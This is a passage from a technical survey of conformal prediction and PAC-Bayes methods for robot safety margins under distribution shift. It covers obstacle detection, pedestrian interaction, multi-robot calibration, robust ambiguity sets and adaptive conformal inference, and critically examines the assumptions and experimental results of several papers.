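| Inflation of the boxes | 0.73 m | 0.02 m |
| Runs without a collision | 90% | about 50% |

With averaged calibration, the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space in every run. Path lengths were comparable for the two methods, so the filter seems to have removed most of the extra path length that a 73-centimetre margin would add. The physical rooms had four to eight chairs, while the calibration rooms had one to five, so strictly the physical rooms were not drawn from the calibrated distribution. The 90% rate is therefore more a sign of robustness than a test of the theorem. Thirty runs are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

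The difference between 73 and 2 centimetres is not all due to closed-loop shift. The averaged threshold allows errors at 15% of viewpoints, so many crossings would include at least one error even if the robot's views followed the calibrated distribution exactly. The paper does not include the baseline needed to isolate the effect of the shift, which would be a third threshold based on the worst error along the paths of one fixed planner.

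In a simulated experiment that tests the shift more directly, Dixit and colleagues changed only one planner setting, the weight on the remaining distance to the goal.

| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over viewpoints | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over viewpoints | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst case over viewpoints | 1 | 0% | 0% |
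| Worst case over viewpoints | 10 | 2% | 0% |

A misdetection here means that the robot's free space overlapped a real obstacle at some point in the run. The higher weight moved the visited states further from the sampled ones for both methods, and misdetections became more frequent. The paper concludes that a stronger shift also leads to more collisions under averaged calibration, but in these figures the collision rate fell from 14% to 2%. The results do show that the averaged threshold does not reliably indicate safety after a change to the planner, since the collision rate changed sevenfold with the same detector and rooms.

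In the main simulated comparison over 100 new rooms, the worst-case method had no collisions, but the robot reached its goal slightly less often than with the baselines. Fine-tuning the detector on some of the rooms before calibrating on the rest can close part of this gap. The usual training loss for box detectors treats boxes that are too small and too large alike, so the team used a loss that puts more weight on the part of the obstacle left uncovered.

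| Rooms for fine-tuning | Rooms for calibration | Inflation | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

None of these versions collided. The last one has the best-trained detector but needs the widest margin because it has only 100 calibration rooms. With so few rooms, 99% confidence requires using the seventh-largest score, which is further out in the tail than the 44th-largest of 400.

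### Remaining assumptions for static rooms

Covering every viewpoint removes only the shift caused by the planner. New rooms must still come from the calibrated distribution, so a building with glass walls, or with furniture that the detector handles worse, can break the guarantee whatever path the robot takes.

The obstacles also have to stay still, because once the filter marks an area as free, it never changes that label. If a person then walks into the area, the map will not show them. Adding moving objects to the calibration set is not enough to fix this.

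The 2,000 sampled states must represent all states. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that checking every state would be infeasible, and they use the same samples for calibration and motion planning. A physical robot also takes pictures from states between the samples, and the guarantee extends to those states only if the errors there are no worse than at the sampled ones. An engineer can test this on held-out rooms by running the detector from extra viewpoints and counting how often the required inflation increases.

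Finally, the safe planner needs the robot's position. It allows random sensor errors if they depend on that position, since they then count as part of the environment. Errors that change over time at the same position are harder to include.

### When people react to the robot

Around moving people, a robot that planned for the worst case over every path it could take would have to prepare for every possible reaction, which would leave it very little room to move. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the robot's plan in steps and limits how much each step can change people's behaviour.

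Their running example is a car and a pedestrian. In each of a series of rounds, the car drives one fixed plan many times and records how the pedestrian moves. The nonconformity score of a run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any time during the run. From these scores, the team computes a threshold q at the chosen coverage. This q is valid for the plan that produced the data, but the next plan needs a margin before anyone has seen how the pedestrian reacts to it.

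The method gets that margin from a sensitivity assumption. Let u be the sequence of commands in the old plan and u′ the sequence in the new one, and let y and y′ be the resulting paths of the same pedestrian with the same intentions. The assumption is that there is a constant β with

max over t of ‖y′_t − y_t‖ ≤ β · max over t of ‖u′_t − u_t‖.

A change in the car's commands can shift the pedestrian's path by at most β times the size of that change. The prediction error can't grow by more than the path shifts, so a margin of q plus β times the change in commands is enough for the new plan. This method uses robust conformal prediction, which enlarges a threshold to cover any disturbance up to a stated size.

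One circularity remains, because the planner needs the margin to compute the new plan, and the margin depends on how different the new plan is. The planner can search for the smallest margin that satisfies the condition, computing a candidate plan for each one. A quicker solution adds a second assumption, that changing the margin by one metre changes the commands by at most L. With κ = βL, a change of one metre in the margin moves the pedestrian by at most κ metres, and the new margin r′ has to satisfy

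r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where r is the old margin. If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

- r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, so the margin shrinks;
- r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r, so the margin grows.

Suppose the car starts with a margin of 2 metres, the measured threshold is 1 metre and κ is 0.25. The new margin is 1.2 metres. Reducing the margin by 0.8 metres could change the pedestrian's path by up to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 metres, so the correction adds 0.2 metres to the threshold. Without the correction, the margin would drop to 1 metre, a value measured when the pedestrian was reacting to a more cautious car.

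The guarantee applies to each round separately. With confidence 1 − δ over the data from the last round, the next plan, if the planner finds one, keeps the required distance in at least a fraction 1 − α of its runs. The first margin must already be safe, so in practice it has to be large enough for any plan the car might use. An earlier iterative method offered a guarantee only after its updates had converged, which they may not do.

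### What the interactive method achieved

In the car simulation, the pedestrian walks at a steady pace and moves away from the car, more strongly as the car gets closer. The predictor deliberately ignores this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target was 90% coverage. The margin shrank from its cautious starting value and settled near 0.78 metres, while coverage stayed at the target throughout. With recalibration every round but no sensitivity term, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had stopped changing. Coverage also collapsed with a threshold of about 0.54 metres, which was calibrated on pedestrians who did not react to the car.

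These failures are much larger than the few percentage points one might expect from a mild shift. The regions are tubes around a predicted path, and the pedestrian's reaction moves nearly every actual path in the same direction. When a tube's margin is smaller than that displacement, nearly all the paths fall outside the tube.

In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others. The first margin was 8 metres and κ was 0.6. The first round gave a threshold of about 1.31 metres, so the update rule set the next margin to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or about 3.8 metres. After five rounds the margin was close to 1 metre, and the drone made better progress towards its goal than with any of the other methods. The experiment provides little evidence about safety, because no collisions occurred with any method, including those without the correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to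 the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The margins converged in this experiment, but the proof of convergence does not cover it, because the proof requires κ below one third. The safety guarantee requires only κ below 1.

### How strong the sensitivity assumption is

The assumption behind β is the weak point because it rules out abrupt decisions, which people make all the time. A pedestrian at a kerb either crosses or waits, and a slight change in the car's speed can change that decision and so shift the pedestrian's position by several metres. Even the simulated pedestrian breaks the assumption at very short range. The model pushes the pedestrian directly away from the car, so as the distance approaches zero, a tiny sideways shift in the car's position reverses the direction of the push.

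The proof includes a formula for β, built from the sensitivity at each time step. For the simulated pedestrian, over the 50 steps of a run and only at distances above the required 0.8 metres, the formula gives a β of roughly 190. A change of one centimetre per second in the car's commands would then add 1.9 metres to the margin. The formula is correct but far too cautious to use, because it assumes that every small difference keeps growing until the end of the run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that the β it gives grows exponentially with the length of the run, and suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead. One runs the planner with a range of margins, measures how much the plans and the pedestrian's paths change between them, and takes the steepest slope. One must then subtract the chance that this estimate is too low from the confidence in the guarantee.

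In a simulator this is straightforward, because reusing the random seed reproduces the same pedestrian. Real people can't be replayed. An engineer can compare the average behaviour of different people under two plans, but that isn't the quantity in the assumption. For a robot among real pedestrians, β is therefore largely a modelling judgment, and the 90% guarantee is only as reliable as that judgment.

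The method also needs a lot of data. With a target of 90% and a confidence of 95%, the rule for computing q gives no usable threshold with fewer than 150 runs per round. Each change of plan needs a new set of runs, and the car simulation covered at least 20 rounds, or 20,000 drives. Each round also has a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration. Over 20 rounds these chances add up to 100%, so the theorem puts no useful limit on the chance that at least one plan was less safe than promised. An engineer who wants a claim about the whole series has to choose a smaller δ for each round, which requires more data or a larger margin.

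### Teams of robots that calibrate together

Sensitivity is easier to establish when the other agents are robots whose software the engineer can inspect. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies the same idea to cooperating teams. The margins cover errors in the robots' own models and estimates, such as the difference between a drone's predicted and actual acceleration. Changing one robot's margin changes its path and, through shared estimates and formation control, its teammates' errors.

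Because robots on the same mission affect each other, the method treats a whole mission as one example. For each class of robot, it ignores the largest errors, one for each permitted failure, and uses the next largest as the mission's score. With five robots and one permitted failure, the score is the fourth-smallest error. If that score is low enough, at least four of the five robots stayed within their margin.

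The sensitivity assumption now concerns this score directly. If the team flew the same mission, with the same noise and starting positions, under margins r′ instead of r, the score of class c would rise by at most κ_c‖r′ − r‖. After each batch of missions, the robots compute a threshold q_c for every class and choose new margins that satisfy

q_c + κ_c‖r′ − r‖ ≤ r′_c for every class c.

Among the margins that satisfy this, the robots choose small ones that are not too far from the old ones. If no margins satisfy it, they return to the cautious margins they started with. They compute this by exchanging messages with their neighbours, and stopping the exchange early can make a threshold too large but never too small.

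In one simulation, teams of three ground robots and three drones kept a formation while passing obstacles. Over ten updates with 300 missions each, the margins shrank and coverage stayed above the 90% target for both the ground robots and the drones. With the sensitivity set to zero, coverage fell below the target after the first update and more robots hit obstacles. When each robot instead calibrated its own margin without accounting for changes in the others' margins, the drones' coverage fell below the target after the fifth update.

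In this simulation, κ was 9.4 for the ground robots and 10.3 for the drones. With κ that large, an update can close at most about a tenth of the gap between a margin and its threshold. A margin can't grow, because any increase would require an even larger one, so if the errors exceed the current margin, the team has to return to its starting values. Cherenson and Panagou don't derive the two κ values, so the coverage in the formation task is an empirical result that depends on them being large enough.

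They do derive κ for a simpler task in which six drones of two types share a load. The calculation traces how a change in the margins affects the rule that divides the load, and then the drones' motion. It gives 0.106 for the lighter type and 0.324 for the heavier one. In simulated pairs of missions with identical noise, the measured sensitivities all stayed below these limits. The final margins were somewhat conservative, covering 99.9% and 96.1% of missions against a target of 90%. The derivation works because the engineer knows the controller's equations and the limits on the size of the disturbances, neither of which is available for pedestrians.

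## Covering a bounded shift in advance

The sensitivity assumption limits how far the robot's plan can move the people around it, but many shifts have other causes, such as nightfall, a move to another building, or a corridor filling up at the end of the working day. The engineer may have no data from the new conditions but still be willing to set a bound on how much they can differ from the old ones. Robust conformal prediction uses this bound to compute a larger margin, which the robot uses from its first mission.

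The engineer defines the ambiguity set by choosing a radius r and a way to measure the distance between two distributions. The threshold must then achieve the chosen coverage for every distribution in that set.

### From a distance to a threshold

For a fixed threshold C, the only thing that matters about the deployment distribution is how often scores stay at or below C. Suppose this happens with probability β under the calibrated distribution, and let g(β) be the lowest probability it can have anywhere in the ambiguity set. The engineer finds the smallest β with g(β) ≥ 1 − δ and uses the score in position

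k = ⌈(K + 1)β⌉

instead of position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. The procedure is the ordinary conformal rule with a stricter target. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, prove that it works for a large family of distances, provided the calibration scores are independent draws. They also show that g depends only on the distance and the radius, not on the predictor or the shape of the score distribution. An engineer can therefore work out the stricter target before collecting any data.

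The radius only has to bound the distance between the old and new distributions of scores. A bound on the distance between the old and new distributions of whole episodes also works, because computing a score from each episode cannot increase a distance of this family. But that bound can be much larger than necessary. For example, repainting the walls may change every image without changing any score.

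### Total variation, displacement and KL divergence

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the probability that the score exceeds C is at most δ − r under the calibrated distribution, it is therefore at most δ in deployment, so the engineer applies the ordinary rule with δ − r in place of δ. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), on predicting during operation whether a system will meet its specification, states the same result as g(β) = max(0, β − r). With 99 scores, a 95% target and r = 2%, the threshold is the third-largest score instead of the fifth-largest.

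The radius r bounds the fraction of deployment episodes that can differ from calibration. Suppose the calibration episodes included no wheelchair users. If at most 2% of deployment episodes include one and the rest are as before, the total variation distance is at most 2%. The method treats those episodes as the worst case, so r must be smaller than δ. If 5% of episodes could contain anything, no finite margin could guarantee 95%.

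Other shifts make every error a little larger. Suppose someone knocks the camera and each estimated position moves by up to 10 centimetres. If an episode's score is a distance, it rises by at most 10 centimetres, so the engineer adds 10 centimetres to the threshold C. In general, if no score rises by more than w, a threshold of C + w has at least the coverage in deployment that C had before the shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use this form of robustness for pedestrians who react to a car. If the score divides each error by its typical size σ, w has to be on the same scale. For example, a shift of 10 centimetres counts as 2 for a forecast whose typical error is 5 centimetres.

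The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which PAC-Bayes control uses to compare distributions over policies, can also compare distributions of scores. It depends on how much more or less common each outcome becomes. A shift of KL divergence r can lower coverage from β to z only if

z ln(z/β) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ r,

and g(β) is the smallest z that satisfies this. For β = 0.95 and z = 0.90, the left-hand side is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05), or about 0.021. So a KL radius of 0.021 is enough to turn 95% coverage into 90%. For a fall from 99% to 90%, the same calculation gives 0.144.

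| KL radius | Coverage left if calibrated at 95% | Coverage left if calibrated at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.021 | 90% | 96% |
| 0.144 | 80% | 90% |

The least favourable shift with a KL divergence of 0.021 makes the worst 5% of episodes twice as common and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. At 0.144, the worst 1% become ten times as common. Most shifts of the same size reduce coverage less because they aren't concentrated on the worst episodes. For example, if the scores are normally distributed and all rise by a fifth of a standard deviation, the KL divergence is about 0.02, but coverage falls only from 95% to 92.6%.

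Protection against the worst case also requires more data. To guarantee 90% at a radius of 0.144, the engineer calibrates at 99%, which takes at least 99 episodes instead of nine to produce a finite threshold. To guarantee 95% at the same radius, the engineer calibrates at about 99.9%, which raises the minimum to more than 900 episodes.

Another drawback of KL divergence for robots is that it is infinite if deployment can produce anything that was impossible under the calibrated distribution. For example, a detector that encounters a glass wall for the first time may make larger errors than were possible before, and then no finite KL radius covers the shift. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, criticise earlier robust methods for excluding such cases.

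### Small errors everywhere and a few large ones

Aolaritei and colleagues combine displacement with total variation. Their ambiguity set, based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, has two radii. Every score may move by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of the scores may then move anywhere. The worst-case threshold is

C = (the 1 − δ + ρ quantile of the calibrated scores) + ε.

Setting ε to zero gives total variation, and setting ρ to zero gives pure displacement. A move to a new building might add 10 centimetres to every error and introduce an unfamiliar kind of obstacle in 2% of episodes. For a 95% target, the engineer calibrates at 97% and adds 10 centimetres. Neither pure form would describe this shift usefully. Every score has changed, so the total variation distance may be close to 1, and the rare large errors would make w very large.

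An engineer can also use the formula in reverse, to check whether a robot's existing margin would still give enough coverage after a stated shift. With a margin q, coverage under any shift in the set is at least F(q − ε) − ρ, where F(s) is the fraction of calibrated scores at or below s. The experiments by Aolaritei and colleagues are on image classification, including photographs from wildlife cameras, and involve no planner.

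### Reweighting a known change

The engineer doesn't need to assume a worst case if they know exactly how the inputs change. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* weights each calibration example by the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how many times as common the input x is in deployment as in calibration. The threshold becomes the smallest C for which the calibration examples with scores up to C carry at least 1 − δ of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new episode, whose score is treated as infinite.

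Suppose 80 of 100 calibration episodes took place by day and 20 at night, matching a robot's usual mix, and the robot will now work equally often in both. Each daytime episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night-time episode 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the largest errors all occurred at night, the 95% threshold is the second-largest error, whereas the unweighted rule would use the fifth-largest. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly measured as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it falls from 100 to 64.

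This works because day and night are two categories with known frequencies. Cauchois and colleagues point out that the likelihood ratio is hard to estimate when x is an image. Reweighting also corrects only for covariate shift, so it can't account for people walking faster at night than they did when the engineer recorded them.

Robust methods cover such changes, but their prediction sets are conservative because they protect against every combination of changes at once. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the method of Cauchois and colleagues for this and gets less conservative sets by treating a change in the inputs separately from a change in the outcomes for given inputs. For a robot, the frequency of night missions is often known from a schedule, so the engineer can limit the worst-case allowance to changes in how people behave.

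### The robust PAC-Bayes bound

A radius can also extend a certificate for a whole policy. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the new environments come from a distribution whose KL divergence from the original one is at most B, and bound the expected cost there. Their starting point is an inequality that holds for any divergence of the family Cauchois and colleagues use. Inserting the formula for KL divergence directly gives

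new cost ≤ B + the average of e^(C − 1) over the original environments,

where C is the cost of one episode, between 0 and 1. For a policy that never fails, C is always 0 and the right-hand side is B + 1/e. Since 1/e is about 0.37, the bound cannot certify a failure rate below 37%, however good the robot is.

The paper tightens this bound in three steps. It states the KL version as B plus the average of e^C, minus 1, which is equivalent to adding 1 to every cost before applying the inequality. This removes the floor of 1/e, but the bound still cannot fall below B. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality replaces the average minus 1 with the logarithm of the average, which is never larger. For the final certificate, Majumdar and colleagues use the KL-inverse twice instead of either form, first to bound the true cost in the original environments from the training cost, and then to bound the cost in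 the new environments from that result.

The table below compares the four forms for B = 0.0819, the value in their experiment, assuming the engineer knows the exact failure rate in the original environments.

| Form of the bound | Never fails | Fails in 0.5% | Fails in 5.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL formula inserted directly | 45.0% | 45.3% | 48.4% |
| Stated KL version | 8.2% | 9.0% | 17.5% |
| Donsker–Varadhan | 8.2% | 9.0% | 17.1% |
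| KL-inverse | 0% | 5.4% | 16.6% |

Replacing the first form matters for every policy, while using the KL-inverse matters mostly for very reliable ones. For a policy that never fails, the KL-inverse gives a value of zero. This is correct under the assumption, because a shift with finite KL divergence cannot give positive probability to an event that had zero probability before. In practice, the certificate stays above zero because the engineer can never confirm a failure rate of exactly zero from a finite sample.

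In the experiment, the simulated ground robot again drove among cylinders. The cylinders in the training environments tended to be narrow, and those in the new environments had an average radius 11 centimetres larger. The team defined both distributions, so it could calculate B exactly.

| Environments | Robust bound, trained on the original distribution | True collision rate of that policy after the shift | Ordinary bound, trained on the new distribution |
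|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 8.1% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 9.6% |

The robust bound held, and some correction was necessary because the ordinary bound for the original distribution, computed from 5,000 environments, was 7.0%, below the 8.2% collision rate after the shift. But the correction makes the bound much looser. A company could guarantee a collision rate of at most 17.0% with 500 environments from the new distribution, compared with 18.5% using 10,000 from the original distribution. More data from the original distribution doesn't close this gap, because most of the remaining gap comes from B.

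### Generating calibration data for the conditions observed

A robust margin is smaller when the calibration distribution is closer to the deployment distribution. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a single fixed calibration distribution, so the radius of its ambiguity set has to cover the whole distance to the new conditions. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, move the centre of the set instead. They assume that the robot can observe a parameter, such as traffic density or visibility, that largely determines how the people and vehicles around it behave. A generative model produces calibration scores for the observed value, so the radius only has to cover that model's error.

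The generator is a conditional diffusion model. During training, random noise is added to real examples in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to predict the noise added at each step. To generate a new example, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. It is "conditional" because the network also receives a description of the situation, which here consists of the observed parameter, the time of the forecast, the time being forecast and the agent. A second network estimates the average error for that description, so the diffusion model only has to learn the deviations from that average.

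Rahaman and colleagues have the model generate prediction errors directly, because generating whole trajectories takes too long during a mission. They score each episode by its largest normalised error. A model predictive controller then uses the robust threshold. If the radius is at least the distance between the generated and the real scores, and the planner finds a path at every step, the robot stays safe for the whole mission with probability at least 1 − δ.

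The model can generate as many scores as the computer allows, but they contain only what it learned from its training episodes. Generating more scores reduces the sampling error of the threshold but not the error of the model. Real data is therefore still needed, and the training episodes should come from many different conditions.

### Ten shifted corridors

Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor, which the robot shares with two moving agents, one of which comes towards it in its own lane. In the fixed calibration data, both agents keep almost exactly to their lanes. In the ten test environments they also drift sideways, a little further in each one, and move slightly faster. The observed parameter is their average sideways speed, which the robot measures briefly at the start. The diffusion model was trained on every second environment. Of the five left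 out, four lay between training environments and one lay just outside their range.

The experiment compared four ways to set the margin for a 90% target.

| Case | Calibration scores | Robust correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recorded under one fixed condition, as in Lindemann and colleagues | None |
| 1 | Generated for the observed sideways speed | None |
| 2 | Generated for the observed sideways speed | Radius estimated from test data |
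| 3 | Generated for the observed sideways speed | Radius calculated from the diffusion model's error |

Without feedback, the robot followed an open-loop plan. It violated safety constraints frequently in case 0 and sometimes in case 1, so generated data alone were not enough to prevent violations. With feedback, the robot replanned at every step, and collisions became rarer even where coverage had dropped. Cases 2 and 3 kept the target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments, with and without feedback.

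In the results with feedback, few collisions are weak evidence that the margins are valid, because a robot that replans can avoid people whose movements its margins failed to cover. The comparison also doesn't include a robust correction around the fixed calibration data. Rahaman and colleagues argue that a margin with this correction would be too conservative, which is plausible given how far the agents drift, but they don't test this in any of the four cases. They do show that the generated scores are closest to the real ones when the model receives the correct sideways speed, and get further away as the error in that speed grows.

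The correction in case 3 wrongly treats its radius as a limit on the largest movement of any score. The radius only limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root mean square of how far scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If 1% of scores move by 1 metre and the rest don't move, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 10 centimetres, and a margin enlarged by 10 centimetres doesn't cover the scores that moved. Case 3 still reached its target, but this is an empirical result that doesn't follow from the theorem.

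The Lévy–Prokhorov formula can fix this. If the 2-Wasserstein distance is W, at most a fraction (W/ε)² of the scores can move by more than ε, so the engineer can set ρ to that fraction. With W at 10 centimetres and a 90% target, one valid choice is to calibrate at 95% and add about 45 centimetres. That addition is more than four times the correction in case 3, and it might remove much of the advantage over a simpler method.

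It is also unclear whether the method is fast enough for real-time use. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step. With 500 to 1,000 generated scores, which Rahaman and colleagues found sufficient for the 90% target, a step took less than half a second. They consider this fast enough because it is under their limit of one second. But the simulation advances an eighth of a second per step, so computing a decision could take up to four times as long as the interval between decisions.

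A bounded shift seems easy to cover in advance. The scores depend on the observed parameter and not on the robot's position, so an engineer could calculate thresholds for a range of parameter values before deployment and have the robot look them up. Rahaman and colleagues leave changes within an episode and agents that react to the robot to future work.

### Who chooses the radius

Every formula above depends on a radius that engineers cannot determine from the calibration data. Rahaman and colleagues say it cannot be known without prior knowledge, and they propose estimating it from a few trajectories recorded under the new conditions. If there are none, the engineer pools recordings from the most similar known conditions, which works only if the new conditions resemble those. Failing that, the radius becomes a "tuning knob" that engineers adjust until the robot behaves acceptably.

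An engineer who has deployment data for estimating the shift could instead calibrate on those data directly. For a 95% guarantee, 19 episodes from the new site are enough to compute a finite threshold with no radius. Estimating the shift by measuring how often new scores exceed the old 95% threshold, to within about two percentage points, takes roughly 475 episodes. Case 2 is open to this objection because its radius came from test data and the experiment did not include a robot calibrated on the same data.

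Cauchois and colleagues try to estimate the radius from the calibration set. Their method searches for the region of inputs where the predictor does worst, among regions containing at least a chosen share of the examples. It then raises the threshold until coverage reaches the target even in that region, and calculates the radius that corresponds to this threshold. In a building where a fifth of the episodes take place in crowded rooms, the search might find those rooms, and the resulting margin would also suit a day when every room is crowded. They call the procedure well motivated "but still heuristic". It guards only against conditions in the calibration set becoming more common, so it would not prepare a robot for glass walls if the calibration set contained none.

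A company can use data from past moves to set the radius instead of relying on judgement. Suppose it has brought robots to 19 new sites and measured the shift in scores at each one. If the past sites and the next one are exchangeable, the largest of the 19 shifts is at least as large as the next one with probability 95%. With that largest shift as the radius, the next mission at the new site fails with probability at most 5% plus δ. However, measuring the shift takes hundreds of episodes per site, and few companies have 19 comparable sites, so the radius will remain a judgement for most robots.

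But an ordinary guarantee also has a radius, which is zero, and that is rarely right. Cauchois and colleagues cite a study that rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedure. The accuracy of published models still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and by more than 11 on the other. A robot that moves to a different building will usually see a larger change than that. If an engineer states a radius of 2%, a client or regulator can question it and later missions can contradict it. A guarantee that merely assumes exchangeability gives them no stated figure to check.

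A radius smaller than the real shift still helps. If an engineer prepares a 95% guarantee for a KL divergence of 0.021 and the real value is 0.144, coverage stays above about 87%, compared with 80% for a margin that allows for no shift. The engineer can also report the guarantee for a range of radii. The choice of distance matters as much as the radius, because an operator can judge whether a camera might shift by 10 centimetres, or whether one visitor in fifty might use a wheelchair, but hardly anyone can judge whether a KL divergence of 0.08 is realistic for a particular hospital.

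## Adjusting the safety margin during operation

A robot doesn't need a safety radius chosen in advance if it can compare each predicted position with where the pedestrian actually went. It can widen its margin after errors that were too large and narrow it while the forecasts are good. Adaptive conformal inference does this with a rule that has a proven long-run miss rate under any shift, but the guarantee no longer covers any particular moment or mission.

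### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the conformal threshold but vary the failure probability that goes into it. Let α be the share of misses the engineer will accept, where a miss means that the truth fell outside the predicted region. At step t, the robot computes its threshold for a working level α(t) instead of α. Once it has observed the outcome, it sets

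α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A lower working level gives a wider margin.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and a covered step raises it by 0.005. So nine covered steps cancel one miss, which matches a 10% miss rate. In the table below, the robot has a fixed list of 99 past scores, and a pedestrian starts to move unpredictably at step 3.

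| Step | Working level α(t) | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 10th-largest score | Covered |
| 2 | 0.105 | 10th-largest score | Covered |
| 3 | 0.110 | 11th-largest score | Missed |
| 4 | 0.065 | 6th-largest score | Missed |
| 5 | 0.020 | 2nd-largest score | Missed |
| 6 | −0.025 | Infinite | Covered |
| 7 to 12 | −0.020 rising to 0.005 | Infinite | Covered |
| 13 | 0.010 | Largest score | |

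Three misses in a row are enough to make the region infinite, because with 99 scores the conformal rule has no finite threshold for a failure probability below 1%. The region then stays infinite for seven steps, all of which count as covered. After a long run of covered steps, the working level can instead rise above 1, which makes the region empty, so the next step is certain to be a miss.

### What the long-run guarantee covers

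These two extremes keep the working level between −γ and 1 + γ, because it can only rise once it is below zero and only fall once it is above 1. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

number of misses − αT = (α(1) − α(T + 1))/γ.

The right-hand side cannot grow with T, so the miss rate has to approach α:

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT).

This holds for every sequence of data, even one that an adversary has chosen. With α = α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.019 after 1,000 steps but can be as large as 0.19 after 100.

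The 0.19 limits how far the miss rate can fall below the target, so it is less alarming than it looks. By the same equation, there can be at most (α(1) + γ)/γ = 3 more misses than planned, or 13 in 100 steps and 103 in 1,000. A short run may therefore be much too cautious but only slightly too risky on average.

With a smaller step size, the margin adjusts more slowly. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 in their experiments, so the working level would fall from 0.1 to below zero only after 23 misses in a row. A larger step size makes the margin swing between too wide and too narrow. According to their theory, larger steps are better when conditions change faster, but engineers rarely know beforehand how fast conditions will change. Later versions run several step sizes in parallel and give more weight to those that have recently worked best.

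Gibbs and Candès first tested the adaptive threshold on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a 90% coverage target. With a fixed threshold, coverage fell below the target for long periods, for example for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive threshold, coverage stayed within the variation expected from chance. The adaptive threshold worked much less well when they scored absolute errors instead of errors relative to the predicted volatility. A robot that adapts its safety margin probably also benefits from dividing each forecast error by its typical size.

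### Why the average does not protect one moment

Adaptive conformal inference guarantees only average coverage over many steps. A rule that used an infinite region nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would achieve exactly 90% coverage and be useless to a robot. Adaptive conformal inference normally behaves far better than that, but its guarantee doesn't rule out such behavior. Gibbs and Candès also bound the typical error at a single step, but only with further assumptions, including a particular statistical model of how conditions change.

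The dangerous case for a robot is a quiet period followed by sudden movement. Suppose a pedestrian stands still for 180 steps and every forecast is right. The working level climbs from 0.1 to 1, and the margin shrinks to almost nothing. If the pedestrian then walks off unpredictably, the forecasts can miss up to 23 times in a row before the margin becomes infinite, which takes more than a second at 20 decisions a second. The long-run guarantee still holds throughout, because the total is 23 misses in 203 steps, or 11.3%.

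One could apply the same update once per mission, counting a miss if any forecast error in the mission exceeded its margin. With α and γ both at 0.05, at most 52 of the first 1,000 missions could then contain a miss. However, if the first two missions both contained a miss, the margin would be infinite for at least the next 18, and the robot would have to stand still throughout them. The robot also could not adjust the margin during a mission.

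### A drone and a frisbee

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) brought the method into motion planning. It uses the model predictive controller of Lindemann and colleagues, but with adaptive thresholds instead of fixed ones. The robot needs no calibration trajectories because it collects its scores during the mission. The long-run guarantee also holds under closed-loop shift, where the robot's path affects how people move.

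Planning several steps ahead delays adjustments to the margin, because the robot cannot check a ten-step forecast until ten steps have passed. Dixit and colleagues therefore use a time-lagged score, the distance between the current position and the position that was predicted τ steps ago for this moment. Each τ has its own working level and threshold. In their experiment, the planner made 20 decisions a second and looked ten steps ahead, so its longest forecasts were half a second old before they could affect the margin.

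The theorem covers only one-step forecasts. If the planner finds a path at every step, the average probability of keeping the required distance is at least 1 − α, minus a term that shrinks with time. The margins for later steps are estimated from older errors, which is reasonable, but no proof shows that they hold for the path the robot is about to plan.

An infinite margin would stop the planner, so Dixit and colleagues cap it at the largest physically possible error, given how fast the obstacle can accelerate. The guarantee still holds if this cap is correct, because no one-step error can then exceed it.

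They tested the method with a simulated drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, using 1,000 simulations for each permitted failure probability. The comparison methods estimated forecast uncertainty either with a bootstrap, which resamples past data, or with an extended Kalman filter, which assumes normally distributed errors. These are the results at a permitted failure probability of 5%.

| Method | Runs in which the planner found a solution | Those runs without a collision | Average closest distance |
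|---|---|---|---|
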